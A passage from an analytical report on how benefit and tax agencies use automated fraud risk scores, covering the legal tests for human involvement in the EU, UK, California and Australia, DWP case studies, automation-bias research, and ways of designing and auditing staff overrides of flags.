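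This route doesn't require proof that a decision was "solely" automated. A judge can quash a refusal by an official who read several documents but treated the score as binding. But the rule protects discretion, and many benefit decisions apply fixed conditions, such as whether a parent lives in Britain. A claimant challenging one of those decisions would have to argue instead that the official failed to make reasonable enquiries or had no proper evidence. He would also need some record of what happened, such as an instruction to accept every flag, because a single click seldom shows whether the official had a closed mind.

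Requiring a human decision can hurt a citizen, as an Australian case shows. In 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter agreeing to settle his debt for about A$839,000 if he paid by the end of January, and indicating that this amount included interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. An officer had entered information into a system that generated the letter from a template, but had not seen the letter before it went out.

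In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two to one that the tax office had never decided to waive the remaining interest. The majority held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no officer had reached it. Judge Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to technology that made decisions without human thought.

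The majority's view has a practical justification, because a faulty template could otherwise bind a tax office to thousands of concessions that no official intended. But the taxpayer could not see how the office had produced the letter, and he bore the cost of its mistake. Australia's main judicial review statute applies to decisions, so under that view someone who receives an automated refusal may have no decision to challenge under the statute.

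Article 22 gives people extra protection when no human is involved in a decision, but Pintarich lost the benefit of an official promise because no human had made it. Legislation can avoid that result. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the responsible official's own. Citizens can then appeal against the decision, although any mistake the computer made has full legal force until they do.

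### What counts as human involvement

Britain has one of two recent sets of rules that try to define the human role. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

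California's privacy regulator sets a more specific test, under which a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the computer's output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These rules cover businesses that make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. They don't cover state benefit agencies, but a public body could borrow the definition.

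| | EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to public bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main test | Whether the score plays a determining role | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Whether a person understands the output, reviews other evidence and can change the result |
| Consequence if the decision is automated | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed with safeguards | Allowed, with notice and rights to information and, with exceptions, to opt out |
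| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since 5 February 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026, with compliance on automated decisions due by 1 January 2027 |

For most personal data, the British Act also replaces a general ban on automating decisions with permission to do so, as long as the organisation informs people, lets them respond, and gives them access to human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules remain for health data and other sensitive information, which many benefit claims contain. If Home Office caseworkers were found to have had no meaningful involvement in a decision, it would therefore not always be unlawful, but the department would have to provide safeguards it might otherwise omit.

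An official with forty seconds per file would probably fail California's test, because she could not review the other evidence. The official in the incentive model might pass it, because she can understand the score, read the documents and have full authority to pay the claim. She may still accept a flag she doubts to avoid blame and extra work. California's three requirements do not address that pressure. Britain's open-ended wording would let a regulator consider it but doesn't require it. The human oversight duties in the EU's separate AI Act depend just as much on conditions in the office.

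### A broad or a narrow reading

A broad reading of "decision" stops an agency from avoiding Article 22 by having an official sign off on the score. It also lets a regulator intervene while a system is still being designed, and gives claimants a way to learn about a score that shaped their case. If courts look at what staff do, agencies also have a reason to make sure staff properly review scores. The 2025 Austrian ruling gives them less reason to do so if formal authority and good instructions are enough.

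The case for a narrower reading is that agencies must choose whom to check somehow, and checks guided by a score that is often wrong can still find far more fraud than the same number of random checks. If every selection needed its own statute, agencies might have to give up useful tools for years or go back to staff hunches, which are harder to inspect. Supporters of a broad reading can answer that lawmakers are free to authorise selection and that a public debate about safeguards is worth some delay. That answer is stronger for a new system than for one a tax office already depends on.

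The Dutch approach is workable because it lets scores direct attention but requires a person to intervene before serious consequences begin. Its list of minor effects should be applied carefully outside taxation. A taxpayer can usually wait a few more weeks for an assessment, but the warehouse worker needs his benefit to pay the rent. If a flag delays his first payment by two weeks, it may have significantly affected him before any official opens the file.

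## Requiring reasons that stand without the score

The legal tests mostly concern whether a person took part in a decision. One remedy for default acceptance is to restrict the grounds for the decision instead. An agency may refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit only for independent reasons, meaning reasons drawn from the evidence in the case that would justify the decision without the score. To apply the rule, a checker covers up the score and reads what is left. If that does not justify the decision, the agency has to withdraw it or find better evidence.

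Suppose the official in the warehouse worker's case had written this:

> This claim is refused. The bank account is three weeks old and two other claimants have used the address. The claim presents a high risk of fraud.

The last sentence only restates the score. The two facts before it are true and don't mention the score, but they aren't adequate reasons either. Plenty of honest people open bank accounts and share houses, and the official would not have refused an unflagged claim on those grounds. These facts probably also raised the score, so repeating them adds no evidence.

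Now suppose that she had made enquiries and they had gone badly for him:

> You claim £480 a month in rent. On 6 May the owner told us the room has been empty since January. We asked you about this on 7 May. You have not sent a tenancy agreement, and your bank statements show no rent payments. We refuse the rent part of your claim and will pay the rest.

This refusal would be just as sound with a score of 0.20. The claimant can answer it, for instance with messages showing that the owner takes cash and hides the income from the tax authority. In the original story, where the claimant really does rent the room, the official could not have written such a paragraph without inventing something, so she would have had to ring him.

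A decision can meet this standard even if the score changed the outcome. With the owner's denial on file, the official might have given a man who scored 0.20 another month to find his tenancy agreement, but immediately refused a man who scored 0.81. Refusal would be justified in either case, but the score determined who got the extra month. Requiring independent reasons therefore protects people from unfounded decisions more reliably than from unequal treatment.

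Agencies can build the rule into their work in at least four ways.

| Design | What happens to the warehouse worker's claim |
|---|---|
| Judge first | The official reads the file and records a provisional view with reasons. She then sees 0.81, and must explain any change of mind. |
| Hide the score | The official finds the claim in a queue that also contains unflagged claims. She decides it without ever seeing the score. |
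| Reasons both ways | The official sees 0.81 and the recommendation to refuse. She must give reasons whether she refuses or pays. |
| Bar the score as evidence | The official may see 0.81, but a refusal is valid only if the other evidence supports it. |

### Judging first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they take a computer's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an experiment with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants answered first and could then revise their answer, some had to click to see the computer's suggestion, and some had to wait for it. All three groups followed wrong suggestions less than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking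 more than they helped others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chose its software by staff satisfaction might choose a less effective design.

Later experiments tested the judge-first version on other tasks. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged defendants accused of various crimes. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before forming their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong.

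Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent without necessarily making them better at spotting errors. That would help in an office where 78% of flags are wrong, but it could do harm in the earlier example of an office where 95% are right.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for France's data protection authority, offers a reason why the order matters. In one study, the quality of advice affected doctors' diagnoses whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they had not yet formed a view, rather than out of deference to a machine. Another study found that advice had less effect when it contradicted a person's earlier opinion, although the researchers thought these disagreements gave people the best chance to improve.

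If an official's provisional view is "pay" but the score is 0.81, a benefit office could require her to reread the file. To switch to a refusal, she would have to name evidence she missed the first time, and the high score would not count. The agency would also learn how often officials switch from "pay" to "refuse" because of a score, which an ordinary case record would not show.

### Hiding the score

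Britain's DWP goes further and never shows the rating to the staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances. Some evidence from forensic science supports keeping such information from experts. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people are too few to estimate how common the effect is, but the prints had not changed and the examiners were experienced.

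Campaigners have tested DWP's assurances as far as outsiders could. In 2021 the legal group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm they suspected of targeting disabled claimants. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that after three years they had learned that caseworkers did not see the risk score and received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove does not name the model, but its account matches the department's description of the advances system.

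Foxglove concluded that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". The design removes the effect of seeing a score, but not the effect of selecting requests for review. How easily reviewers can guess why they received a request depends on how many low-risk requests are in the queue.

DWP's account of that mix is hard to interpret. According to its fairness assessment, DWP combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", then compares the rate of confirmed fraud in this combined sample with the rate among all high-risk requests. The high-risk rate is 2.9 times the combined rate. If half the combined sample were high-risk, the ratio could be at most 2, and only if reviewers found no fraud in the low-risk half. The department may reweight the sample, or it may mean that it draws the same fraction of each group. In the second case,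 low-risk requests would make up most of the sample but possibly only a small part of what reviewers see.

Publishing the refusal rate for each group would clear this up. It would also test the reviewers, because if they refused low-risk requests almost as often as high-risk ones, they would be reacting to a request's presence in the queue rather than to the evidence.

The hidden rating has already exposed faults in the model. The model flagged people aged 66 and over about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but reviewers were only 0.23 times as likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests as the younger group's. DWP warns that the older group made up just 0.1% of the data, but says it will retrain the model to reduce such mismatches.

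Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. DWP's public record of the tool withholds the data, the model's design and how often the department uses it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined the model after reports of discrimination. In August, the IMA announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. It had received assurance, partly from classified information, that nationality was not a factor in the model.

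That assurance can be true even though the model flags non-UK nationals more often, since other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. The IMA also concluded that European citizens within its remit faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The published figures don't separate Europeans from other non-UK nationals, so this can't be confirmed from them.

### Choosing claims for review

DWP's newer test concerns a much larger group, the existing Universal Credit claims that its Targeted Case Review programme rechecks. The department set up the programme in 2022, after overpayments had reached 14.7% of spending on the benefit, according to its paper for Universal Credit managers, *Targeted Case Review* (2022). In December 2024 Andrew Western, a junior minister, told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose claims for review. By November 2026 it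 was testing a model to help choose them.

Between those dates, in October 2026, another minister told Parliament that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A casual reader could misunderstand this answer. It is consistent with the test because DWP maintains that claim reviews "are not fraud investigations". The distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to produce bank statements or repay money.

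The department's assurance that staff will make every decision does not cover whether reviewers will see the score or whether their queue will include claims the model rated low risk. Researchers quoted by IBTimes UK warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage, and critics also raised concerns about transparency and stress.

The advances model gives critics reason to be wary. An earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that a parliamentary committee concluded DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact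 of machine learning", and that the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that 243,600 of the 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, or 21%, found an incorrect claim. The share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third as the programme grew. These figures include people whom the department had underpaid, so fewer than 21% of reviews found an overpayment, and fewer still can have found fraud. The main independent study, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), draws on interviews with 22 claimants. It raises serious questions about fair process, but so few interviews can't measure an error rate.

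These numbers are a reason to use a model as well as to restrict it. If better selection had raised the share of reviewed claims that were incorrect from 20% to 30% (an illustrative figure), DWP could have found the same 187,800 incorrect claims in 2024-25 with almost 300,000 fewer reviews. But 70% of the claims it reviewed would still have been correct, so a reviewer who treated selection as evidence of an incorrect claim would usually be mistaken.

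A review can also do harm before anyone makes an adverse decision. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose GP had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk. One review ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. The department began another within three months, although it is supposed to wait six, and started another in November 2026. It has apologised, and an independent examiner upheld two of her complaints. Whatever led DWP to select her, a rule about reasons for refusals would not have spared her the repeated reviews, which only limits on selection could have prevented.

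### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool must give a reason only when they reject its recommendation. Requiring a reason for accepting it as well removes that imbalance. In the incentive model, however, fear of blame can still lead an official to accept a flag that is probably wrong.

If a refusal needs real evidence, the result changes because accepting the flag takes more work than overriding it. If it takes 2 units more, k becomes −2. With the model's original figures for benefit and blame, she then needs to be only 67% sure that the flag is wrong, so she pays a claim whose flag is 78% likely to be wrong. But she may also pay every other claim to avoid the work, including the 1,400 fraudulent ones. She should therefore have to give a reason for paying as well, though it can be brief, such as that the tenancy agreement matches the bank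 statements.

Whether having to give reasons improves thinking depends on who will read them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock's review of earlier experiments, concluded that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached it and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it, and if they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have done. An official whose manager expects her to accept flags may therefore just write better arguments for accepting them.

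In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding people accountable for how they decide has a more mixed record. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while an official may never hear what became of a person she refused, so a manager may have only her reasoning to judge.

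None of these experiments required people to justify accepting a fraud flag, and the effect of that requirement in a benefit office remains untested.

### Barring the score as evidence

Courts have long told juries to disregard evidence they should not have heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that such instructions did not eliminate the evidence's effect on verdicts, although explaining why the evidence was inadmissible may have helped. An official who has seen a risk score of 0.81 would probably find it just as hard to disregard. A bar on using the score therefore works better as a rule that reviewers apply than as an instruction to the official making the decision.

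Barring officials from counting the flag also discards information. Suppose an owner is ten times as likely to deny that someone lives at an address when a claim is fraudulent as when it is honest. In the earlier example, 2% of all claims and 22% of flagged claims were fraudulent. The denial raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 17% if the official ignores the flag, and from 22% to 74% if the official counts it. An official who may not count the flag has to pay a claim that is probably fraudulent or keep investigating.

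This is the best objection to requiring independent reasons, but it depends on two conditions that often fail. The agency must know how often its flags are right, a figure DWP does not publish for advances, and the new evidence must be separate from what went into the score. If a shared address raised the score and the official then counts the address again, she will overestimate the chance of fraud. Requiring independent reasons also need not end the case, since a second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the chance of fraud from 17% to 67% without using the score. The flag still helps the official decide where to look.

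American courts have applied versions of this rule. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a decision to end welfare payments must rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and that the decision-maker should give reasons. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, but required them to explain other factors that independently supported the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had done so, although the judge's reasons did not show whether a lower score would have led to a shorter sentence.

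### Reasons and explanations in law

A duty to give reasons applies to the decision itself, whereas a right to an explanation may cover only the computer's part in it. Dutch administrative law requires decisions to rest on sound reasons, and German law generally requires a written decision to state its main factual and legal grounds. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but legislation often requires them. For example, a Universal Credit claimant can ask for a written statement of reasons if the decision notice does not contain one.

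In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what an explanation of a score must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

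For the warehouse worker, such an explanation might be that his score would have been 0.62, below the threshold, if his bank account had been a year old. This would be useful because he could then explain that he changed banks after his separation. But even a clear explanation of the score would not give a reason to refuse him, because having a new bank account is not evidence that he lied.

The ruling applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover an agency whose officials actually make the decisions. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that DWP tells people when an automated decision may have been made in their case, but DWP regards every decision on an advance as made by a human. A refused claimant can appeal as usual but may never learn that a model selected the request.

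Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was drafted to reach further in this respect, covering an organisation's decisions "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect would be entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, but it does not mention ordinary tax assessments or trade licences. It is also unclear whether a decision counts as made on the basis of a score if the official never saw the score.

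Article 86 requires an explanation but does not require the reasons to be good. An agency could comply by admitting that the score was the main element of its decision. The claimant would then know what to challenge, but would need another rule, such as the duty to give sound reasons, to have the refusal overturned.

### Boilerplate, afterthoughts and delay

Officials who must write reasons hundreds of times a month will reuse them. The Home Office's ankle-tag tool supplied the wording for them. Requiring varied wording would not help, because a language model can write a different plausible paragraph for every file. It would be better to require a fact specific to the case, its source, and the claimant's answer to it. A checker can verify such a fact, for example by ringing the owner of a room mentioned in the reasons, but cannot verify "a high risk of fraud" in this way.

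Reasons can also come after the decision. An official who has already decided to refuse a claim because it scored 0.81 may search the file until she finds something to support the refusal. This is harder if she judges the file before seeing the score, because the computer can record when she entered her provisional view and when she opened the score. Courts also offer some protection. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend a housing decision with reasons that differed from those in its original letter. But if the official's search turns up solid evidence, the refusal is still justified, even though nobody searched unflagged claimants' files as hard.

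The extra work may be smaller than agencies fear. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who recorded a provisional finding spent no longer on the task. Gathering evidence in a benefit office would take longer, but mainly for adverse decisions. If DWP had spent an extra twenty minutes on each of the 187,800 incorrect claims it found in 2024-25, the work would have taken 62,600 hours, or about 39 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year. The programme was aiming for 5,930 reviewers. Twenty minutes is only an assumption, and a disputed tenancy could take days, during which an honest claimant may be waiting for rent money. An agency that requires better reasons therefore also has to decide whether to pay the claimant while officials gather evidence.

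## Making overrides usable, visible and measured

A duty to give reasons does little for the warehouse worker if the official who finds grounds to pay him has no easy way to do it. Suppose she calls the owner of the house and learns that the worker rents a room there. She can refuse him by pressing a button, but to pay him she must fill in an exceptions form, send it to her manager and wait. An agency that wants officials to correct wrong flags has to give them a workable way to override them, and check whether they override the right ones.

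### What an override requires

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use her own judgment, and intentions that fit the role, such as treating people fairly. In a benefit office, these conditions translate into seven practical requirements.

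| What the official needs | What this means for the warehouse worker's claim |
|---|---|
| Authority | She can pay him without asking a manager. |
| Time | Her target for closed files leaves room for a call to the owner. |
| Information | She can see why the computer flagged him and the records behind the flag. |
| Equal effort | Paying and refusing take the same number of steps. |
| Protection from blame | If she had good grounds to pay, nobody marks her down when the claim later proves fraudulent. |
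| A log | The computer records her decision and reasons, whether she pays or refuses. |
| A corrected record | The next official sees that the shared address has an innocent explanation. |

Giving staff the authority to override a score may change nothing if they lack the knowledge or time to use it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system. The draft advises organisations to test a tool with the staff who will review its results and to measure how long a review takes. An agency could then set targets that allow enough time for a proper review.

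For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests that a second person check the first person's decision, or that two people assess the case without seeing each other's answers. Requiring a second reviewer for refusals instead of overrides would put the extra work on the decision that harms the claimant. But two reviewers may each rely on the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies its oversight framework to hiring and finds a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

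The information an official needs is often mundane. The Dutch draft describes a person whose address field is empty because the authorities keep the address secret to protect them. A computer may treat the gap as suspicious. An official who sees only a score of 0.81 can't correct that mistake, because they don't know to ask about the empty field. The draft also warns that showing a score in red can suggest that someone has committed fraud.

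Whether accepting and overriding a flag take equal effort depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. If a flag becomes a refusal when a deadline passes, accepting it takes no effort. Although it would lose some money on fraudulent claims, the agency could instead keep the claim open and pay the rent portion in the meantime, so that a claim is refused only when an official decides to refuse it.

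Logging overrides can frighten staff out of making them. The Polish job centres where clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 results kept such a log. According to the Dutch draft, a handbook for clerks stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves". EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Overrides stand out less if the log records acceptances in the same detail and managers ask about both.

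*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. The log should also include what happened next, such as a successful appeal, because neither the official nor the agency can learn from decisions without knowing their outcomes.

After the official pays the warehouse worker, the other two claims at his address are still in the data, and the computer may flag him again at the next review. With IPIC, the Home Office left it to the caseworkers who rejected a recommendation to update the data. Software could instead take the correction from the override form, send it to any other public body that received the flag, and keep the original entry for auditors. Agencies should be more careful about retraining the model on overrides because, as the ICO warns, reviewers' mistakes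 can corrupt the system. Cases that someone has independently re-checked make safer training data.

### Auditing the flags that staff accept

Suppose, for illustration, that staff override 20 of 1,000 flags. As the law firm DLA Piper points out in its guide *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a rate close to zero may mean that the system works very well or that staff rely on it too much.

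To find out which, the agency asks experienced officials to re-check all 20 overridden claims and a random 200 of the 980 accepted ones. To keep the re-check blind, someone first removes the score, the recommendation and the original decision from each file, then shuffles the 220 files together. The re-checkers can phone owners and employers, since a file may contain only what the first official collected. They conclude that 16 of the 20 overrides were right and that 60 of the 200 accepted flags were wrong. If the sample is typical, 294 of the 980 accepted flags (30%) were wrong.

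| | Flag was wrong | Flag was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Staff accepted it | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

So about 310 flags were wrong, and staff caught 16 of them, or 5%. The 2% override rate doesn't show this. Another office might also override 20 of 1,000 flags, 16 of them correctly, but find only 1 wrong flag in a sample of 200 it accepted. That would imply about 5 wrong acceptances in all, so its staff would have caught 16 of 21 wrong flags, or 76%.

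The first office's staff seem able to recognise wrong flags. Of the 20 flags they overrode, 16 were wrong, compared with about 6 if they had picked 20 at random. They may override only when they are almost certain, or they may read a few files closely and accept the rest. In either case, the agency should look at blame, effort and time before it pays for more training.

With a sample of 200, the number of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 350, which would put the share of wrong flags that staff caught between 4% and 6%. Re-checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared one in ten of the claimants whom the computer had rightly flagged, the true number of wrong acceptances would be about 218, and staff would still have caught only about 7% of wrong flags. The agency could measure such mistakes by having two re-checkers read some of the same files separately.

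The audit found 60 people whom the agency wrongly refused, which implies about 234 more among the 780 accepted flags that nobody re-checked. EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after decisions have taken effect, and may leave people outside the sample without redress. With an error rate of 30%, the agency ought to re-check the remaining files. At three hours each, this would take 2,340 hours, or about a year and a half of one official's time. Michigan's unemployment agency did a similar review, but only years after its first automatic fraud findings.

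An overall figure can hide differences between groups. If 98 of the 980 accepted flags concern people who speak little English, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 of these flags, too few to show whether staff check them less carefully. The agency can sample more of that group and adjust for this when it calculates the overall figure. This would help detect selective adherence, which respondents to the Dutch consultation also raised, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

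Regular re-checks may change behaviour as well as measure it. In the incentive model, the official had a 5% chance of having to answer for a wrongful refusal. If the agency re-checks a fifth of accepted flags, that chance rises to 24% (the original 5%, plus a fifth of the remaining 95%). With blame set at 10, her expected blame for a wrongful refusal rises from 0.5 to 2.4, and she overrides once she is 76% sure the flag is wrong, instead of 88%. She would now override a flag with a 78% chance of being wrong. If the agency also removes the extra work of overriding, the threshold falls to 69%.

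### Planting cases with known answers

An agency can test reviewers with invented claims, for which it knows the right answer, whereas re-checking a real claim relies on someone's later opinion. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping and suggests that organisations occasionally slip in misleading data or results to see whether reviewers notice. Airports use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners immediately learn whether they spotted them.

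A benefit office could test its staff by planting files with misleading scores, such as an honest lodger scored at 0.81 and a claimant with a forged payslip scored at 0.10. It should also plant correct flags. If every planted flag were wrong, staff who suspected a test would override the flag for that reason alone, and the agency would mistake this for good judgment.

Invented claims also let the agency test whether officials are deciding for themselves or following the score, which is impossible with a single real claim. The agency can send the same file to 100 officials, showing a score of 0.81 to a random half and 0.20 to the others. If 40 of the first 50 refuse the claim and 10 of the second 50 do, the higher score has raised the refusal rate from 20% to 80%, since everything else in the file is identical. The test works only if officials are used to seeing low-scoring claims in their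 queue, because otherwise a score of 0.20 would reveal the test.

Planted cases are harder to stage here than in X-ray screening. A screener needs only the image, but a careful official may want to ring the landlord, so the testers would have to arrange for someone to answer. Each planted case also takes time from real claimants, and staff who feel tricked may trust managers less. The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from openly questioning an algorithm. Officials are more likely to accept the tests if the agency uses the results to improve the screen, the workload and the training, and tells individuals privately what they missed.

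### Checking claims the computer did not flag

An agency has to check some unflagged claims at random to find out what its algorithm missed, because an audit of flagged claims can't show this. The Dutch authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends that organisations with fraud algorithms consider random checks, and gives the example of an insurer that sends a random 10% of claims for inspection, regardless of the algorithm's estimate. If inspectors don't know which cases were picked at random, they can't assume that the algorithm flagged every file they receive. Random checks can also reveal new kinds of fraud that an algorithm trained on old cases would miss.

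Random samples can also expose discrimination. In the report's example, people of one nationality make 95% of the claims that a travel insurer's algorithm selects for checking, but account for only 15% of the fraud found in a random sample. The algorithm seems to select their claims far too often.

Fraud is rare among unflagged claims, so random checks find few cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the computer missed 600 frauds among 93,700 unflagged claims. An agency that checked 1,000 of these at random would expect to find six or seven frauds, too few to estimate the rate of missed fraud precisely, and would also check more than 990 honest people. It should therefore keep random checks light, for example by comparing records it already holds before asking anyone for documents. The Dutch report points out that a random draw does not by itself justify searching someone's home.

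Section 88(5) of the German tax code allows tax offices to use automated risk management to decide which returns need a closer look, but it sets conditions. The system must pick enough returns at random for a full examination, officials must examine the issues it flags, and officials must be able to choose other returns themselves. The authorities must also regularly review whether the system meets its aims.

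A German tax office therefore has some returns picked by the computer, some by officials and some at random. Comparing how often each group contains errors would show how much the score and the officials each improve on random selection. Officials' choices need this check too, because Boston's inspectors found fewer violations at the restaurants they picked than at those the algorithms picked. Outsiders may never see the German comparison, since the law forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger even-handed and lawful taxation.

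### Which rules require this

| Rule | What it expects of people | How it checks them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people with authority can override high-risk systems | Logs, but no required override rate | Applies to benefit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| Dutch guidance on human intervention | Reviewers have real authority and a manageable workload | Monitoring that includes override rates | Final version published July 2025 |
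| EDPS checklist | EU institutions treat oversight as a safeguard | Error detection rate and override frequency | Published May 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Questionnaire asks whether the department logs overrides | In force since 2019, since amended |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 | Suitable human oversight of high-impact AI | Continuous monitoring of the system | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |
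| German tax code, section 88(5) | Officials examine flagged issues and can pick other returns | Random checks and regular reviews of the system | In force since 2017 |

The AI Act will be the most important of these for European benefit agencies. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand, disregard and reverse the results. Article 26 requires agencies using these systems to give their overseers competence, training, authority and support. DLA Piper notes that agencies can't rely on the developer for this, because the agencies control how much time reviewers have and how managers measure productivity. Agencies must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because people may win appeals years after a fraud finding. In Michigan, Michelle Davison won her appeal in 2017 against a finding from January 2015.

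These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. Some agencies may have even longer, because the Act as passed gave systems already in government use until August 2030 unless their design changed significantly. The Dutch authority's summer 2024 report criticised this long transition and warned that it encouraged organisations to make big changes before the original deadline. The Act's term "AI system" also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, as the report's Dutch original, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), explains. A European scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would therefore probably fall outside these duties.

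The Dutch guidance applies to simple rules too, because it interprets data protection law. The Dutch Data Protection Authority offers it as practical help, although Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes its contents as requirements. Ignoring the guidance is not in itself illegal, but an agency that does so may find it harder to argue that its decisions fall outside the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority acknowledges that the guidance does not settle what counts as a decision or a significant effect. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the authority published draft guidelines on the related duty to explain automated decisions to the people they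 affect.

The checklist in EDPS (2026) comes closest to the audit described above. It covers whether institutions have set indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate, and whether they regularly report them to management. In the example, the error detection rate is 5%, and an agency can't calculate it without re-checking accepted flags. But the checklist is for EU institutions, which don't run national benefit systems.

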